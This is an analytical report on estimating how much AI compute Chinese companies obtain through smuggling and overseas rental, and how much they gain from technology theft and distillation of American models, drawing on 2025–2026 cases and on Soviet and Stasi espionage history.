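Smugglers hide their shipments, so analysts have to start from the ones that were detected. In a December 2025 case, American prosecutors alleged that warehouse workers had relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and declared them as "adapters". The largest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, allegedly using dummy servers to fool auditors.

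Even that figure is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the prosecutors explicitly claimed only that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May of 2025, though other passages in the indictment suggest they believe at least half of all the chips went there. No court has tested these allegations.

In another case from March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with trying to order 750 servers worth $170 million through Thai front companies. An estimate of smuggled compute should exclude failed attempts, so it should count these servers only if they reached China.

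A low number of seizures and prosecutions is weak evidence that there is little smuggling, because the number also depends on how hard officials look. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit, at a time when the government was spending about $55 million a year on enforcing all its export controls.

Resale listings offer another way to estimate diversion. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for complete servers and 400 per listing for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called this data patchy and likely unreliable. The total may be too high, because several brokers may advertise the same servers and sellers may claim a large stock to look serious, or too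 low, because chips that went straight to a large company would never have appeared online.

### From known cases to a total

CNAS estimated the total for 2024 with a computer simulation that repeatedly drew random values for unknown inputs, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. The simulation covered shell companies that re-exported small batches of chips and genuine cloud providers that bought large batches and sent some of the chips on. The median result was 140,000 chips, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

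Epoch AI's estimate from April 2026 is more recent and covers smuggling through the end of 2025. Its researchers estimated the same quantity in two ways, starting with allegations about chips that had left the legitimate supply chain. These added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations are false or overstated, and some smuggling escapes notice, so the calculation is roughly

smuggled compute = alleged compute × fraction that really reached China ÷ fraction detected.

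If half of the alleged compute reached China and a quarter of all smuggling becomes known, the estimate is 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000. This simplified calculation comes close to the median of about 530,000 from Epoch AI's fuller model.

The detection rate is the weakest input, because nobody has measured it for chip smuggling. Epoch AI used a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. In the simplified calculation, a rate of 80 percent gives 176,000 and a rate of 10 percent gives 1.4 million. The CIA or another agency could estimate the rate better by checking what share of the shipments it learned about secretly had also appeared in the press or in court.

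Two of the alleged cases make up 89 percent of the total. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for about 111,000. An error in either figure could therefore change the total by more than all the smaller cases combined.

Epoch AI's other method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024, Epoch assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for chips that bypassed these sellers, it reached a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

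The combined estimate averages the two methods' simulated results, with more weight on the allegations. Its median is 660,000, and its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is narrower than the range from either method. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. But both methods use newspaper reports, and a few cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

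| Source | What it estimated | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Compute smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Compute smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI's median for 2024 is 24 percent higher than CNAS's in chips and 54 percent higher in compute. The gap is larger in compute because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers brought in more H100s and fewer of the weaker A100s.

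Epoch AI describes its median estimate of smuggled compute as about a third of China's compute, and Feith repeated that to the Senate. Epoch's figures imply that China also had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of domestic and lawfully imported chips at the end of 2025. That would put the smuggled share between 19 and 57 percent, with a median of 35 percent. Counting chips rented abroad would lower all three percentages.

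Analysts could reasonably judge in an NIE that smugglers very likely brought more than 200,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Moderate confidence in that judgment seems right because several kinds of evidence support it. A judgment that the total was close to 660,000 would warrant only low confidence.

### Chips rented abroad

The evidence on rented chips consists mostly of cloud contracts, company statements and press reports, and it covers only a few large deals. The Select Committee cites a report that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200 provides about as much compute as 2.5 H100s, so this deal would provide about 90,000 H100-equivalents, almost a third of the compute in all of Epoch AI's smuggling allegations. Alibaba has also reportedly trained its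 Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres.

A contract shows how many chips a customer may use, which could be more than it actually uses. The data centre may still be under construction, or the provider may sell the customer's idle capacity to someone else. Rental periods also matter. A company that rents 10,000 chips for six months gets as much computing as one that owns 5,000 for a year, but an analyst who counts the chips under contract on a given day will record either 10,000 or none.

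When the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' rental of compute in November 2026, it did not say how much they were renting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). It had begun to collect some records in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security required applicants for H200 licences to list remote users in China. Those records would cover only a small part of the market.

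### Why renting was lawful until November 2026

American export controls traditionally apply when a product or technology crosses a border or changes hands. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing power over a network fell outside its rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore generally rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia that nobody could lawfully ship to it in Shanghai, though some customers and uses remained prohibited.

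Analysts should therefore not count earlier rentals as diversion. The chips were where their sellers said they would be, and their owners broke no rule by renting them to a Chinese customer. Analysts should still include this compute in China's total, because training a model in Malaysia rather than China doesn't make it perform worse.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, now requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that it will provide a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The requirement also covers other countries under American arms embargoes, and Macau. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that were already serving them have until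 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to linked data centres as a group. A company could try to stay below it by renting from several unconnected providers. The Bureau also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, so licence records will omit some of the compute that Chinese companies rent.

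The law on buying chips for use abroad has a different history. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. In May 2025 Washington stopped enforcing a broader rule that had absorbed this requirement. Feith argued that this in effect opened a loophole, allowing Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Blackwell servers. In May 2026 the Bureau said that sellers needed a licence for such sales. Analysts therefore have to decide how to classify chips that these subsidiaries bought between those two dates, and tell readers what they decided.

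| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers bring Blackwell chips into China | Violation of US law | Violation of US law |
| A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia buys Blackwell chips | Licence required, according to the Bureau; Feith saw a loophole from May 2025 | Licence required |
| A Chinese company rents Blackwell chips in Malaysia | Generally lawful | Licence required above about 760 H100-equivalents |
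| A Chinese company rents them for a recommender system | Generally lawful | Exempt from the remote-access requirement |

The rule will make comparisons between years difficult. If a Malaysian data centre keeps serving a large Chinese customer without a licence after the deadline, analysts could count its chips as lawfully rented in 2026 but diverted in 2027. The diverted share would jump even though no chips had moved. Analysts could avoid this by reporting smuggled and rented chips separately. The licence applications should also give the agencies far better data on rentals, at least for the companies that apply.

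### Power and satellite images

Analysts can use satellite images and power consumption to check estimates of how many chips are inside China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a data centre with a 100-megawatt supply could run about 70,000 of them. If the four-term sum put 200,000 in that data centre, there would be an error somewhere in the estimates.

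This works better as an upper limit than as an estimate. Many Chinese data centres run far below capacity (see the section on state support), and a site full of older or less efficient chips uses more power for the same work. Satellite images also can't show whether a company bought its H100s lawfully or got them from a smuggler.

According to the Select Committee, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips and that they were "likely clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia". Satellite images could confirm that the data center exists and indicate how much power it might use, but the agencies would need something like an informant, an intercepted message or a supplier's records to identify the chips. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of which chips it had used.

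An earlier press report put the number of chips at several thousand. If there were 5,000, they would equal about 12,500 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled compute. An estimate of the national total could therefore be almost exactly right and still miss the shipment that mattered most to a leading laboratory.

### How large the American lead is

Feith reports an Institute for Progress estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce AI chips equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300s, while Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. The American figure is 43 to 111 times as large. But this compares only one year's production, and Chinese companies also use chips they already have and chips from abroad.

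Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. It estimates that the American total in 2027 would be about 6 times the Chinese total if Washington did not tighten enforcement, and 12 times if it cracked down on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences.

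If American compute stayed the same, Chinese companies would have to lose half of theirs for the lead to double. If all the lost compute went to the United States, they would have to lose about 46 percent. Rhodium's scenario therefore implies that smuggled chips, rented chips and H200s would otherwise supply about half of the compute Chinese companies use in 2027, but it doesn't show how much of that would come from smuggled chips.

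The size of the American lead in 2030 depends mainly on how quickly Chinese factories expand. With strict enforcement, the lead would be 17 times if they expanded slowly and 5 times if they expanded quickly. Rhodium also modelled a deal in which Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers. Under that deal, the lead would peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between the two.

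These are forecasts of what would follow from particular policies, so an NIE could not simply adopt one as a finding.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out AI computing capacity, and it accounts for 39 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations. According to press figures that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for at least $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment at several sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

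That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, or 111,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. They may have been smuggled to China, or they may have been in a warehouse, on a ship or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. The imports and the catalogue may also cover different dates. Epoch AI allowed for these possibilities by setting its lower bound for the number that reached China at zero.

If the missing chips went to China, they belong in the smuggled term. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia found belong in the rented term to the extent that Chinese companies used them. As with Iraq's aluminium tubes, there is better evidence that the chips were bought than of what they were bought for.

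The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026 (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It added six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand at the same time. Anyone who wants to sell American technology to these companies now needs a licence, which the department will normally refuse.

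The Commerce Department said it listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not say any of them had done so. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but that doesn't establish that the company diverted chips either. If intelligence reports led to the listing, an NIE that cited the listing as confirmation of those reports would count the same evidence twice.

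**What officials have told reporters.** On 8 December the New York Times reported that multiple Megaspeed executives had kept in contact with China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency (Political Wire, *Megaspeed Had Multiple Contacts with China's Spy Agency*, 2026). Its report described American intelligence that the government has not published. The newspaper did not name the additional executives, some of whom officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence (Shalev, *US Intelligence Finds More Spy Contacts at Nvidia's Buyer*, 2026).

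Officials disagree about whether Alice Huang, the one executive they have discussed at length, is a spy for China. Deutscher (2026), *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang*, reports that officials who briefed congressional staff in November did not dispute that Huang, who used to work at Megaspeed, had gathered information for China. Some officials think she can be considered a spy, while others see her ties to Chinese intelligence as "more circumstantial". The Justice Department said in November that it had not concluded that she was a spy.

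The New York Times also reported that the ministry has spent at least two years helping Chinese companies obtain and smuggle chips, according to The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). The newspaper traced about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding through companies linked to Huang's family or business associates. Some of it paid for data centres that received Nvidia chips. The research did not establish whether the Chinese military had used them.

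Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its business is legitimate and lawful, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel told the House on 2 December that inspections had shown a real cloud business, Shalev reported. China has called the espionage allegations "pure fabrication".

Nvidia's answer could be correct and still not settle the question. In one of the two smuggling routes in the CNAS simulation, real cloud providers keep some of their chips and re-export the rest, so an inspector who visited one would find working servers and paying customers.

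Intelligence analysts are still trying to determine whether Megaspeed's founders set it up solely to smuggle chips, according to *Multiple Megaspeed employees at heart of Nvidia chip smuggling scandal* (Morales, 2026). The contacts with the ministry are weak evidence on that point, because Chinese law requires citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and a ministry that wanted chips had good reason to approach any large buyer, honest or not.

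Suppose analysts thought there was a 90 percent chance of such contacts if Megaspeed was a smuggling operation and a 60 percent chance if it was an ordinary cloud company. Starting from even odds, the contacts would raise the probability of smuggling only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. Under Directive 203, analysts could call that "likely", although most of the 60 percent would come from the even odds they started with.

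Evidence about the missing chips would help more. Nvidia's sales records should contain their serial numbers. If some of those numbers appeared in a repair request or a photograph from a Chinese data centre, analysts could be highly confident that the matching chips had reached China, even without knowing why the founders set up the company.

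## Working out what theft and distillation gained

A company that copies a rival's work saves time, money or computing power, and analysts assessing Chinese AI would have to judge how much. The counterfactual gain is the difference between what the copier achieved and what it would have achieved without the stolen or copied input.

Suppose a Chinese developer is 6 months behind the best American models, and analysts believe it would have been 8 to 15 months behind without distillation. The gain from distillation is then between 2 months (8 − 6) and 9 months (15 − 6). Testers can measure the current gap, within limits, but nobody can measure what the gap would have been, because there is no version of the company that didn't use distillation. Even a perfect measurement of the current gap would leave 7 months between the lowest and highest estimates of the gain.

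The answer also depends on what the analysts imagine taking away. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the developer has to do without | Months behind | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts with American companies | 7 | 1 |
| All outputs of American models | 10 | 4 |
| All distillation, including from its own larger models | 15 | 9 |

The one-month figure is the most useful to an official deciding whether to pay for better detection of fraudulent accounts, and the four-month figure to someone who wants to know how much Chinese progress depends on American models. The nine-month figure matters least to Washington, which cannot stop a Chinese company from training a small model on the outputs of its own large one. But if an analyst writes only that "distillation gained nine months", readers will probably assume that American models supplied the whole gain.

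In each case, the developer would also have adapted without what it took, perhaps by hiring more engineers, renting more chips or finding a method of its own. The cost of the original American research is therefore usually a poor measure of what a thief gained.

### The rival's own records

The Soviet Union recorded what it gained from Western technology, and Western governments obtained some of those records. According to *The Farewell Dossier* (Weiss, 1995), Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence called "Farewell", photographed and supplied 4,000 KGB documents on the programme to acquire that technology. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in the summer of 1981. The CIA's analysis of the programme became public as the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It drew largely on internal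 Soviet documents (The New York Times, 1985). *How the Secrets Moved East*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the report when describing what officials learned from Vetrov.

The Soviet Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, drew up detailed lists of Western equipment and documents that its designers wanted. Spies, trade officials and visiting scientists fully or partly met about a third of these requests each year. Between 1976 and 1980 they collected more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 technical documents. Designers used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents.

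By the early 1980s, more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year were benefiting in some way from Western material. It raised the technical level of the design in several thousand of them, but shortened or eliminated a stage of research in only a little over a thousand. In the most impressive case, a radar for fighter aircraft, the Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 had saved them about five years of development, and the CIA put the cost of equivalent American research at $55 million.

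Over the whole five years, Soviet records showed savings of 1.4 billion rubles in research costs. Two ministries accounted for almost half a billion of that, which the analysts converted into more than 100,000 years of researchers' work. The conversion adds no new evidence, because it just divides the two ministries' savings by roughly 5,000 rubles per researcher per year.

These records are better evidence than an outsider's guess, but the ministries that used the material also estimated its value, and they reported to the commission that ran the programme. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledges that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to enhance their own role. It still considers the totals conservative, because they left out capital costs and counted most savings for only one year.

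The 1.4 billion rubles in recorded savings is also a gross figure, and the net saving could have been small. The commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year to buy Western equipment and documents, or up to 2.5 billion over the five years. If it spent most of that money, the programme may have cost more than it saved. But the Soviets did not necessarily spend the full amount, and the recorded savings covered only part of what they acquired.

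The most important qualification is that the basic time the Soviets needed to field a weapon stayed "about the same", even though Western documents could cut two years from a research project at an advanced stage and as much as five from one at an early stage. The Soviets seem to have used most of the benefit to build better weapons rather than to field them sooner. An analyst who added up the years saved in research would therefore have badly overstated how much sooner the weapons arrived.

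Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* reports a larger estimate, given to Congress, that Western technology had saved Moscow far more than $100 billion in military research. The Soviet records showed savings of about $640 million in 1980. At that rate, it would have taken more than 150 years to save $100 billion. The records were incomplete and the larger estimate covered a longer period, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

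In November 1984 the Director of Central Intelligence issued an NIE on the possible loss of American space technology to the Soviet Union. It includes a NASA estimate that one set of measurements of how the space shuttle heated up on re-entry could save the Soviets $750 million. That is more than the savings in the Soviet records for all of 1980. The estimates may differ so much because NASA valued the data at American research costs, while the Soviet ministries counted what they would otherwise have spent.

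NASA had published those measurements in 1982, so the Soviets did not need to steal them. The NIE judged that a stolen item usually helped Soviet military programmes more than one obtained in other ways. But the Soviets had stolen only a modest amount of secret space technology, and they learned more in total from other sources, above all published documents. Analysts estimating AI progress could mistakenly credit distillation with gains that came from reading American research papers.

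### Statistics from the Stasi archive

Economists can sometimes estimate what spying gained without relying on the spies' own assessments. The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, logged every item its foreign informants supplied, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to compare the flow of stolen information with the productivity of East and West German industry between 1970 and 1989.

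The database held 189,725 items with dates, sources and keywords. The researchers used the keywords to assign each item to one or more industries. For each industry, they also calculated total factor productivity, which is the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. They then estimated an equation that, in simplified form, was

change in the West's lead = a − b × stolen information in earlier years + effects of other factors.

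The other factors included each side's own research and how far behind the East German industry started. If b is positive, the West's lead shrank more, or grew less, in industries where the Stasi had collected more.

This pattern alone would not prove that spying worked, because the Stasi might have concentrated on industries that East Germany was already modernising. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis in two ways, one using only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period and the other relying on informants who suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave slightly larger effects. In a further check, East German spying did not appear to affect West Germany's lead over other developed economies, which had no access to the stolen material.

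Their published paper concludes that, without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent (not percentage points) lower in 1989.

Glitz and Meyersson (2017) had estimated a much smaller total effect in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, a draft from three years earlier. They put the West's average productivity lead at 189 percent and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. If that means West German industry was 2.89 times as productive as East German industry and would have been 2.953 times as productive, the East-to-West ratio would have fallen from 34.6 to 33.9 percent, a reduction of about 2 percent, compared with 13.3 percent in the published version.

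The estimated effect of a given increase in stolen information hardly changed between the versions. A standard increase narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points in the draft and 7.3 in the published paper, according to ITIF (2022). The large difference probably arose when the researchers then recalculated East German productivity without 20 years of spying. They had a nearly complete archive and two decades of data and still arrived at very different totals. An intelligence agency with a few months of partial records on Chinese AI should expect to do worse.

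The averages also combine industries with very different results. In electronics, the 2017 draft put West Germany's lead in 1989 at 416 percent and estimated that it would have been 562 percent without espionage. A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and the benefit was largest in industries already close to the West German level.

Spying also tended to displace East Germany's own research. If the Stasi had stolen less, East German companies would probably have invented more, so a calculation that removes only the theft overstates the gain. According to the 2017 draft, the historian Kristie Macrakis considers the programme ultimately a failure, because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and money went into stealing technology instead of developing it. Glitz and Meyersson found signs of the same harm but concluded that the benefits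 outweighed it.

### How much time spying saved the Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of theft speeding up a weapons program. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program one or two years.

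The next Soviet bomb is some evidence for that estimate. In 1951 Soviet scientists tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy. If they could do that, they probably could have built some kind of bomb by about then without Fuchs. The inference is imperfect, because they had learned a good deal from making the copy.

A second difficulty is that, besides a design, the Soviet Union needed to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium, and the uranium supply largely determined the pace. Suppose a team needs five years to design a bomb alone or three with stolen plans, and four years to produce the plutonium in either case. If both tasks start together, the bomb takes five years without the plans and four with them, so the plans save two years of design work but bring the bomb forward by only one.

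The Soviet leadership also distrusted the stolen information and used it partly to check its own scientists' results. Checking a result this way may prevent a serious mistake without appearing to save time. Analysts also cannot measure the gain by how much the 1949 test surprised Washington, because poor American forecasts caused part of the surprise.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If a Chinese laboratory has to wait six months for chips, distilled data that saves three months on another part of the work may not bring its next model forward at all. If it has enough chips but too little good training data, the same distilled data could bring the model forward by the full three months.

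### What investigators have found about distillation

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting knowledge from American models on an industrial scale. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies said the activity had been going on since late 2024 and, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, listed the American models each company had targeted.

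The agencies' strongest judgment was that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies processed billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, in millions of exchanges. Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is common in the industry but objected to its scale and what they called its malicious use.

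Release dates help limit estimates of how much each model could have contributed. The agencies named Anthropic's Fable 5 as a source for Moonshot's models, but Anthropic released it in June 2026, and British and American testers were already examining Kimi K3 in July. Fable 5 could therefore have influenced only the last weeks of Kimi K3's training, and it cannot have contributed to the original Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025. Older American models may have contributed much more. An analyst needs this kind of timeline for every model the agencies named before estimating what each one added.

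American companies had made their own accusations in February. Anthropic said it had found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that generated more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and it attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. OpenAI told the House Select Committee that several major Chinese developers and some university laboratories had shown behaviour consistent with prohibited distillation. According to Mahmood, OpenAI also said these developers had been using its models to filter training data and imitate human feedback, as well as to generate answers.

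Chinese documents confirm the general practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records, and found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs*, 2026). In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages for smaller Qwen models.

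The documents are useful because the people who wrote them had no reason to invent evidence against themselves. But researchers publish what they are comfortable disclosing, and a paper about a small model may reveal little about how the same company built its best one.

Some widely quoted evidence is weaker. Mahmood points out that DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. This suggests its training data contained text from ChatGPT. DeepSeek could have collected that text deliberately, or picked it up by accident because people had posted large amounts of it online.

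### Why query counts measure effort

The count of 16 million exchanges measures how hard the Chinese companies tried on one company's service, rather than what they gained. It leaves out exchanges that Anthropic missed, and may include some in which employees were using Claude for ordinary work.

MiniMax accounted for about 80 percent of the queries in Anthropic's total. If benefit rose in line with queries, MiniMax should have pulled well ahead of its Chinese competitors. Yet the strongest Chinese open-weight models in the tests described earlier came from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu. MiniMax may have asked less useful questions or made poorer use of the answers, or the others may have relied more on American models other than Anthropic's.

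A small amount of data can also have a large effect. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. A company watching for unusually high traffic might not notice someone collecting 5,000 answers.

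Comparing the amount of copied text with all of a model's training data can instead understate the gain. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about 0.1 percent of the data for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. But developers usually add such examples near the end of training to teach specific skills, and at that stage a good solution to a hard problem helps far more than an average web page. The Stasi study likewise found that a few items provided most of the gain.

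The query count can also change without a matching change in the gain. If Anthropic improves its detection, the count rises even when the copying stays the same. If a Chinese company gets better at choosing questions, the count may fall while the benefit grows.

### The skill needed to use stolen knowledge

A rival has to understand stolen technology to benefit from it. The 1985 report describes how Soviet engineers copied American computer chips so closely that one copy's part number included that of the original, the Intel 8080A. The analysts expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and master the manufacturing steps. They predicted that the gap with the West would widen even if the Soviets kept acquiring the chips.

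In another example, the Soviets had extensive American data on the space shuttle by 1971 but showed little interest in it. According to the 1984 NIE by the Director of Central Intelligence, they probably decided to copy it in 1973 or 1974. Their own shuttle first flew in 1988, seven years after the American one, and never flew again. The NIE estimated that the Soviets usually took five to ten years to get a critical technology from acquisition into a weapon, though in some recent cases they had taken only two or three.

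Distillation is much faster than that, because developers can train on a model's answers directly, without first building a factory. But a developer still needs a good base model, enough chips to train it and engineers who can recognise bad answers. Glitz and Meyersson's result suggests that the companies closest to the frontier may gain the most from copying, and these companies would also have done best without it.

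Theft of technical documents falls somewhere between the two. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI technology, including how it runs its data centres. Mahmood quotes Ding telling a Chinese group chat that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The verdict established that he stole the documents, but not that any Chinese company replicated the technology.

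A thief who stole a model's weights, its trained parameters, could run the model almost immediately, given enough suitable chips. If the thief had been six months behind, the theft would close the entire gap at once. But the thief's engineers would not learn from the weights how to build the next model, so the gain could shrink within months unless they worked out the training methods or stole again.

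### Training with and without a stronger model

Researchers can measure the gain from distillation with less guesswork by training two copies of the same base model, only one of which learns from a stronger model's answers. The difference between the two copies' test scores is the gain from distillation on those tests.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 includes a comparison of this kind. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards the correct ones. That copy solved 47 percent of the problems from a 2024 American school mathematics competition. Another copy, trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared largely with R1, solved 73 percent.

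This is strong evidence that distillation can greatly improve a small model. It is weaker evidence of what Chinese companies gained from American models, because R1 is Chinese. A developer cut off from American models could still learn from R1 or its successors. An experiment to measure the American contribution would train one copy of the small model on the best answers from American models and another copy on the best answers from Chinese models. If the scores were 73 and 70 percent, the American contribution would be three points rather than 26.

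The results may not apply to the largest models either, because the closer a model is to the frontier, the fewer stronger models there are to distill from. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

Converting a score difference into months requires another assumption, the rate of progress. On CAISI's scale, American models had been gaining about 57 points a month. If distillation added 200 points to a Chinese model, it would be worth 200 ÷ 57 ≈ 3.5 months at the American rate. But if the Chinese developer could have gained only 30 points a month by itself, the same improvement would have taken nearly seven months. The second calculation is closer to the time distillation saved, but it depends on a rate that nobody has observed.

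Developers often test the effect of leaving out part of their training data. If an intelligence agency obtained a Chinese company's internal results from such tests, those results would be the closest AI equivalent of the Farewell documents. They would probably be better evidence, because a Soviet ministry could only estimate what a project would have cost without Western help, while an AI company can train the model with and without the data. Agencies would still have to check that the tests used full-size models and that managers had not selected the most flattering results.

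Analysts could also borrow the design of the Stasi study. American companies know roughly which skills each group of accounts was trying to copy, such as programming or mathematics, so analysts could check whether a Chinese model improved faster in the skills its developer copied most. But the developer would probably work hardest on those skills anyway, and that work could also explain the faster improvement. A sudden mass closure of accounts, which resembles the Stasi's loss of informants, would be a better test. If progress then slowed in the copied skills but not in others, that would be good evidence that the copying had mattered.

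### The dispute over how much it mattered

US officials and people close to Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation helped. One US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. AsiaOne reported that two people familiar with the developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

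Distillation could be both the main reason the gap narrowed and one factor among several, for example if it accounted for 40 percent of the narrowing and four other factors for 15 percent each. The more serious problem is that the factors work together, so nobody can divide the progress neatly between them.

Suppose good engineering alone would have narrowed the gap by three months, and distillation alone by one, because weak engineers could do little with the data. Together they narrow it by eight. Removing distillation would then lose five months of progress and removing good engineering would lose seven, which adds up to 12 months, more than the total. Two people could therefore correctly attribute five of the eight months to distillation and seven to engineering.

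Mahmood argues that the steady lag of Chinese models behind American ones supports the official's view, because distillation would naturally produce such a lag and independent innovation would be highly unlikely to. A steady lag does fit distillation, since a company cannot copy a model before it exists. But it would also appear if Chinese researchers mainly learned from American papers and products, or if they reached each level of computing power several months later. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation has accelerated Chinese AI.

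In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee similarly claimed that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Taken literally, this means the progress would largely disappear without the extraction, which even extensive proof that the companies copied American models does not establish.

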